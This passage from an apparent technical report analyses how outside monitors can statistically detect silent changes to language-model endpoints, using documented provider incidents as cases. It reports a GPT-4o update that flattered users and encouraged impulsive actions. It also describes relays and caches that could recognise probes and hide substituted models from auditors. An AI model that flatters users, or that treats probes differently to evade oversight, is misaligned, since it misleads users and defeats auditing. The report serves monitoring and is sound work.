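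Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. As Horace He explains in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a server processes requests in batches, and for efficiency its software divides up the additions differently depending on the batch size. That size depends on how many other people are using the service. The same request can therefore produce different scores at busy and quiet times, even though the server would give identical results for an identical batch.

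In He's experiment, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered a question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, although they should all have been the same. The answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which may explain why a provider would not adopt it.

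The effect of load on a test depends on the probe. Suppose a change in load raises the score of "yes" by 0.01 relative to "no". At temperature 1, the running example's rate moves from 0.300 to 0.302, and even a monitor who knew both rates would need over 400,000 answers to detect the change. For a border input at temperature 0.01, the same fluctuation turns an even split into 73% "yes" and 27% "no". Border inputs are therefore as sensitive to changes in load as they are to small updates.

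Hardware also causes variation. Providers may spread requests across different kinds of machine, and Leshin and colleagues warn that this can make it hard to tell a change from an endpoint that is "always somewhat unstable". Such a mixture could have caused DeepInfra's repeated alarms. After each alarm, Stability Monitor uses the latest replies as its new baseline, so an endpoint that keeps moving between two states can set off alarms indefinitely even if nobody updates the model.

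Routing can also make consecutive answers dependent. Zhang and colleagues simulated a gateway that sent 30 percent of 80 requests to a substitute model. When each request was routed independently, IRIS detected the substitution every time. When the gateway sent about 16 requests in a row to the same model, detection fell to 77 percent. False alarms did not increase, because the simulated gateways that made no substitutions used only one model. A change detector could still raise false alarms on an endpoint that has always alternated between two slightly different machines, because a long run on one machine can look like a change.

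Large samples make false alarms more common when the monitor collects each sample all at once. Suppose the chance of a "yes" averages 30 percent but varies between sessions with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A test that compares two sessions of 800 answers at a nominal 5 percent level would then raise an alarm about 22 percent of the time. A permutation test shuffles answers between sessions and so treats each answer as independent evidence about the endpoint, although all the answers in a session share the same conditions.

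### Evidence of daily and weekly cycles

Demand for language models rises and falls with the working day, so load could produce regular cycles in the answers. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They scored all 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.632, with no upward or downward trend. Regular cycles accounted for 20.3 percent of the variance in the scores over time and moved the expected score by up to 0.139 between peak and trough.

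The evidence for a cycle is weaker than it appears from those figures. None of the six significant periods was 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain that a daily rhythm that varies over the week should instead appear at about 21 and 28 hours, and they found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9. The spacing of the peaks implies that they searched about 88 frequencies. If the 5 percent significance threshold applied to each frequency separately, four or five would be expected to exceed it by chance. They had no measurements of server load, so their suggestion that providers save computing power at busy times remains a hypothesis.

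*Agents of Discovery* (2025) describes a smaller test of GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but its average performance stayed fairly stable. Together, the two studies make cycles plausible but don't establish how common or large they are.

### Alarms over harmless drift, and possible repairs

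Suppose cycles do exist and the running example's rate is 0.25 for half of each day and 0.35 for the other half. The hypothesis that all answers come from one distribution is then false, so a test is correct to reject it. The alarm doesn't violate the test's false-alarm bound, which covers only streams whose distribution stays constant. But it doesn't show whether the provider altered the service, which is what the monitoring was meant to detect.

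Whether a test detects the daily cycle depends heavily on how many answers the monitor collects at a time. A monitor that sends one probe an hour collects 12 answers in half a day, which provide only about 0.07 nats of evidence against a constant rate of 0.3 before the rate swings back. Two sessions of 800 answers, one in each half of the day, together provide about 9.6 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 14,000.

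A monitor can remove the effect of a regular cycle by choosing probe times at random and shuffling the answers. Suppose it picks 168 times independently and uniformly within each week, collects the answers, and shuffles them before adding them to the stream. Each answer is then a draw from the same weekly average distribution, and the draws are independent if the cycle is the only thing that links them. The guarantees for independent answers then hold again, even if the shape of the cycle is unknown, but the monitor cannot use the answers until the end of the week. Random timing without shuffling is not enough, because answers from a busy afternoon would still be next to each other in the stream. The method also does not help with irregular drift, such as a surge in demand that lasts for a month.

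A simpler precaution is to compare complete cycles. Each 24-reply window in the logprob study spans a full day, so a daily cycle largely cancels out. Sampling at the same hour every day also hides a daily cycle, but it leaves the other 23 hours unmonitored. Another advantage of the four-day rule for border inputs is that a weekend is too short to trigger it.

Irregular drift requires a concurrent reference. If the monitor sends the same probe to the endpoint and to a reference at the same moment, Shekhar and Ramdas's bet stays fair as long as both have the same distribution at that moment, even if that distribution keeps changing. But it is hard to find a reference that drifts with the endpoint. A self-hosted copy doesn't handle the provider's traffic. Another provider's endpoint has its own traffic, and the IRIS comparison suggests its answers would probably differ from the start. Two endpoints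 at the same company might drift together, but the monitor would then miss an update to both.

Leshin and colleagues publish a looser version of this comparison. Each day they measure how far each provider's replies are from the pooled replies of all the other providers serving the same model, then divide that distance by the median across providers, so a score of 2 means twice the median distance. This allows for permanent differences between providers and cancels shifts they all share, but the score is descriptive and has no false-alarm rate.

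Saha and Ramdas's Markov detector can treat short-range dependence as normal, because it lets the chance of a "yes" depend on the previous answer. It would account for little of a daily cycle. In the example, hourly answers would be "yes" about 31 percent of the time after a "yes" and just under 30 percent after a "no", so they would look almost independent to the detector.

### Whether probes get the same treatment as other traffic

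All of these methods assume that the provider treats probes like ordinary requests. A fixed prompt that arrives every hour and asks for one token is easy to recognise. Miao and colleagues describe a relay that inspects prompts and sends suspected probes to the advertised model, while paying customers get a cheaper one. The endpoint would then pass every test, and no statistical correction could help, because the monitor would never sample the model that customers receive.

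A provider could also store the logprobs for a known prompt and keep returning them after an update. Chauvin and colleagues argue that storing answers to every prompt would take too much memory. A provider could store answers to short prompts only, which would force monitors to use longer and more expensive ones. The researchers also expect a provider caught doing this to suffer more than one that had only failed to announce an update. These arguments are reasonable, but the paper does not test them. Caching can also interfere with monitoring when the provider does not intend to deceive. Fireworks disclosed in 2024 that it used semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests. If such a cache answered a repeated probe, the monitor would count one old answer many times.

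Providers can also make monitoring harder for ordinary commercial reasons. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This ended one-token probes there, although OpenAI's own interface still accepted them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest disguising a probe by placing it inside a real task. The user asks the model to begin its reply with a short random string and then answer the actual question, and sends the same request to a trusted endpoint for comparison. To avoid detection, the provider would have to recognise the instruction within normal work and also imitate the trusted model's random strings. The wording of the request affects the strings, so the auditor needs reference answers to the disguised version as well. When IRIS learned from undisguised probes and was tested on disguised ones, it identified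 models from eight replies with only 40 to 74 percent accuracy. Zhang and colleagues regard a router that adapts to the meaning of each request as the main unsolved threat.

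## Documented incidents and changes that reach only part of the traffic

Providers occasionally publish the cause and dates of a change in their models' answers, which gives outsiders confirmation that field monitoring usually lacks. Together AI's redirection of an entire model was easy to detect because it affected every request. The incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have described were mostly harder to detect from outside because they reached only some requests, products or subjects, and several ended within days.

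### Three bugs in Claude in August 2025

In August and early September 2025, three unrelated bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), written for Anthropic, explains each of them.

The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. The share rose after Anthropic made a routine change on 29 August to how it spread work across its servers, and it reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August, as InfoQ (2025) reported. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting was rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies, with a peak of 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests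 on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

The second bug began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. It lasted until 28 August on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and until 2 September on Sonnet 4.

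The third bug was in the step that selects the most probable tokens before the random draw. Some parts of the software used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. Engineers had added a workaround for a related fault in December 2024. They removed it on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate sorting method. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as batch size. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests too.

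Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the routing error from 5 August to 4 September. Complaints did not jump until 29 August, more than three weeks after the error began, and nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's routine change. McAllister gives several reasons for the delay. The company's evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults appeared. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic has since built more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

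The three bugs would have looked different to an outside monitor. The routing error came in two steps, and the first was tiny. The corrupted output started abruptly and could appear on any subject, but only in occasional answers. The third bug appeared and disappeared depending on conditions that no outsider could see.

### How evidence shrinks with the share of traffic

Suppose a fraction e of answers comes from Q and the rest still come from P, with no way to tell which is which. The monitor then samples from the mixture

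Q_e = (1 − e) × P + e × Q

In the running example, the chance of a "yes" becomes 0.3 + 0.2e. For small e, the evidence per answer is approximately

D(Q_e||P) ≈ (e²/2) × Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x) = 0.095 × e²

The average evidence per answer shrinks roughly with the square of e, the share of traffic that the change reaches, because two effects multiply. The number of extra "yes" answers falls in proportion to e, and each "yes" is weaker evidence of a change because it is only slightly more likely than before. When the change reaches 16 percent of traffic, the "yes" rate is 0.332 and each "yes" adds 0.101 nats of evidence, compared with 0.511 when it reaches all traffic. The average evidence per answer falls from 0.0872 to 0.0024 nats. By Lorden's formula with A = 100,000, the detection delay rises from about 132 answers to about 4,800, or 200 days of hourly probes.

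That figure assumes a test designed for a rate of 0.332. A CUSUM designed for a complete move to 0.5 would lose 0.055 nats per answer on average and would probably never detect the change. The mixture test, which requires P but not the new rate, would take about 6,400 answers. Someone without a reference would also need a longer history. At a lifetime false-alarm level of 0.001, a 90 percent chance of detection requires at least 2,350 answers from before the change, compared with 68 for a complete change.

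### Telltale answers

The stray Thai characters would have been much easier to detect than a small shift in the rate of "yes". Suppose a faulty server puts a foreign character into 10 percent of its answers, while the unchanged model does so once in 100,000 answers. If the faulty server handles 16 percent of requests, each answer with a foreign character adds 7.4 nats of evidence, and two close together are enough for an alarm. Halving the server's share halves the frequency of these answers but lowers the evidence from each by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The detection delay therefore grows roughly as 1/e, where e is the server's share of requests, instead of 1/e².

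| Share of answers affected | Rate of "yes" | Delay, yes-or-no probe | Delay, foreign characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 132 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 510 | 31 |
| 16% | 0.332 | 4,800 | 113 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 48,700 | 440 |
| 0.8% | 0.3016 | 1.9 million | 4,200 |

The delays in the last column are slightly too short, because the score rises in a few large jumps and usually overshoots the threshold.

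Zhang and colleagues prove a simple version of this result for their random-string audit. Let q be the chance that an altered answer is a telltale, meaning one the original model almost never produces. A test that raises an alarm at the first telltale misses the change with probability at most exp(−eqm) after m queries, so the number of queries needed is proportional to 1/e. If the substitute is too similar to the original to produce telltales, any test needs on the order of 1/e² queries.

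Zhang and colleagues mixed answers from pairs of distinct models and measured how many queries were needed to reach an AUC of 0.95. The median was roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries for shares of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, so it halved each time the share doubled. When they mixed in answers from the same model at another temperature, the number of queries was proportional to 1/e², where e is the share, so halving the share quadrupled the number needed. The audit they recommend for actual use also followed the 1/e² law, because it gives up the faster 1/e rate for better control of false alarms.

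A monitor that records only "yes" or "no" would have discarded the Thai characters, so a third category for unexpected output is worth the small added complexity. A prompt with a practically certain answer would have been a good probe for the bug that dropped the most probable token. The serving software typically keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 0.99 or 0.999. If the right answer alone exceeds that limit, an unchanged model cannot give any other, so one wrong answer is strong evidence of a change. Such a probe is the opposite of a border input, which a monitor chooses because its answer is so uncertain.

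### Changes to the product around the model

In other incidents the model stayed the same. According to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorized change to the prompt of xAI's Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made it bypassed the company's review process. The Decoder (2025) reported that the bot then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, after Grok briefly censored certain sources.

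The May change was abrupt and easy to spot in the bot's replies on X, at least for prompts that triggered it. Probes sent to xAI's API would probably have missed it, because the altered prompt belonged to the bot on X. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Anyone can now compare two versions of the text without statistics, provided the published prompt is the one in use.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released new weights for GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. By the next day free users had the earlier version back but paying users were still waiting, so a monitor on a free account and one on a paid account would have recorded different dates.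 Probes that asked for an opinion of the user's work or plans would probably have detected the update soonest. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch, so this one was less exceptional than the publicity suggests.

The complaints about Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026 turned out to have three causes, all in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to changes in Claude Code and two related products:

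- On 4 March the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It told users in a dialog box, so this change was not silent. It reversed the decision on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a feature to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made this happen at every later turn instead of once, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
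- On 16 April it added an instruction that limited final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

None of these changes affected the programming interface, so a monitor who sent probes there would have correctly reported no change while Claude Code users correctly reported a decline. Even a monitor inside Claude Code would have missed the second change if they opened a fresh session for each probe. The third change should have been easier to detect from the length of answers than from their accuracy. If the drop was from 80 to 77 percent correct, a test of accuracy at A = 100,000 would need about 4,200 questions, and the instruction was in place for only four days. For Opus 4.7 there was no change to detect, because Anthropic released that model and the instruction on the same day.

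Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. Its internal evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems, and two unrelated experiments hid the second bug from its staff.

### Changes confined to certain subjects

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it placed two sets of restrictions on the model that depended on what a user asked. It announced the first, under which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some sensitive topics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share at less than 5 percent of sessions. The second set made Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, and users received no notice when these restrictions applied. Anthropic disclosed them in the model's system card, a technical document published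 with the release. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, Anthropic estimates in the card that they affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The methods listed include altered prompts, added fine-tuning and steering vectors, which adjust the model's internal activity. Critics called these restrictions "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologized two days after the launch, as The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reported.

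Whether a request falls in the 0.03 percent depends on its topic, whereas the 16 percent of misrouted requests were a random share. A probe about distributed training might meet the restriction every time, while one about cooking never would. But the restriction was there from the first day, so a change detector could find only a later tightening or relaxation.

When a visible feature such as the subject might separate altered answers from unaltered ones, the monitor should keep a separate score for each group. Suppose someone rotates through 100 subjects, each with a probe like the running example, and the model changes on only one subject. If all the answers go into a single score, e is 0.01 and the delay is about 1.2 million answers. With a separate CUSUM for each subject, detecting the change takes about 132 answers on the affected subject, or 13,200 across all 100. The threshold can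 stay at ln A, because each answer still starts only one new test and Lorden's argument applies to all the tests together.

The same approach works for accounts. Companies may release a new version to some users first, so a monitor with one account sees either a complete change or none. If 16 percent of accounts move to the new version at random, a monitor with 14 accounts has a 91 percent chance that at least one of them has moved. In that case, scoring each account separately would detect the change after about 1,850 answers in total, compared with 4,800 when the altered answers are scattered at random.

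### Gradual rollouts and short-lived changes

If a provider moves traffic to a new model steadily over four weeks, the early days contribute almost no evidence, because evidence grows with the square of the share of traffic moved. With hourly probes and A = 100,000, even a test that was always given the current share would take about 23 days to raise an alarm. A CUSUM designed for the complete move to 0.5 would take about 26 days, since its score would start to climb only once almost half the traffic had moved. An abrupt change would take five and a half days to detect. Comparing each day with the day before, as the logprob field trial did, works poorly for a gradual rollout because the average moves by only about 1/28 of the full change per day. Comparing each day with a fixed early baseline avoids this problem.

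After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make its models less capable. These measures should help the company catch mistakes early, but they will make it harder for outsiders to tell when some changes happened.

A change may end before the test accumulates the 11.5 nats of evidence that A = 100,000 requires. The table applies the running example to the documented dates. It assumes, for illustration, that the affected answers moved from 0.3 to 0.5, because nobody has published how far any probe's answers shifted.

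| Change | Duration | Assumed share | Nats from hourly probes | Probes per hour needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 routing error, first phase | 24 days | 0.8% | 0.004 | 3,300 |
| Sonnet 4 routing error, second phase | 6 days | 16% | 0.34 | 33 |
| Bugs in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 56.5 hours | 100% | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o update | 4 days | 100% | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Code length limit | 4 days | 100% | 8.4 | 1.4 |
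| Claude Code reasoning effort | 34 days | 100% | 71 | 0.2 |

The assumed shares of affected traffic are generous, because 16 percent was the figure for the worst hour, not for all six days. The Opus bugs, whose duration comes from Willison, also degraded only some answers. Even with these shares, an hourly probe would on average have gathered too little evidence in five of the six cases. Sending more probes helps far more than lowering the threshold. At A = 1,000, the test would still need 6.9 nats of evidence, and false alarms could come every six weeks on average.

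Once a provider publishes the dates of an incident, a monitor who kept the answers can test them again. The provider's dates fix the start and end, so the test doesn't have to allow for a change at any possible moment. For the 56.5-hour incident, a monitor with hourly probes and a long earlier record could compare the 56 answers inside the window with a known rate of 0.3. At a 1 percent false-alarm level, that single test would detect a move to 0.5 about three times in four.
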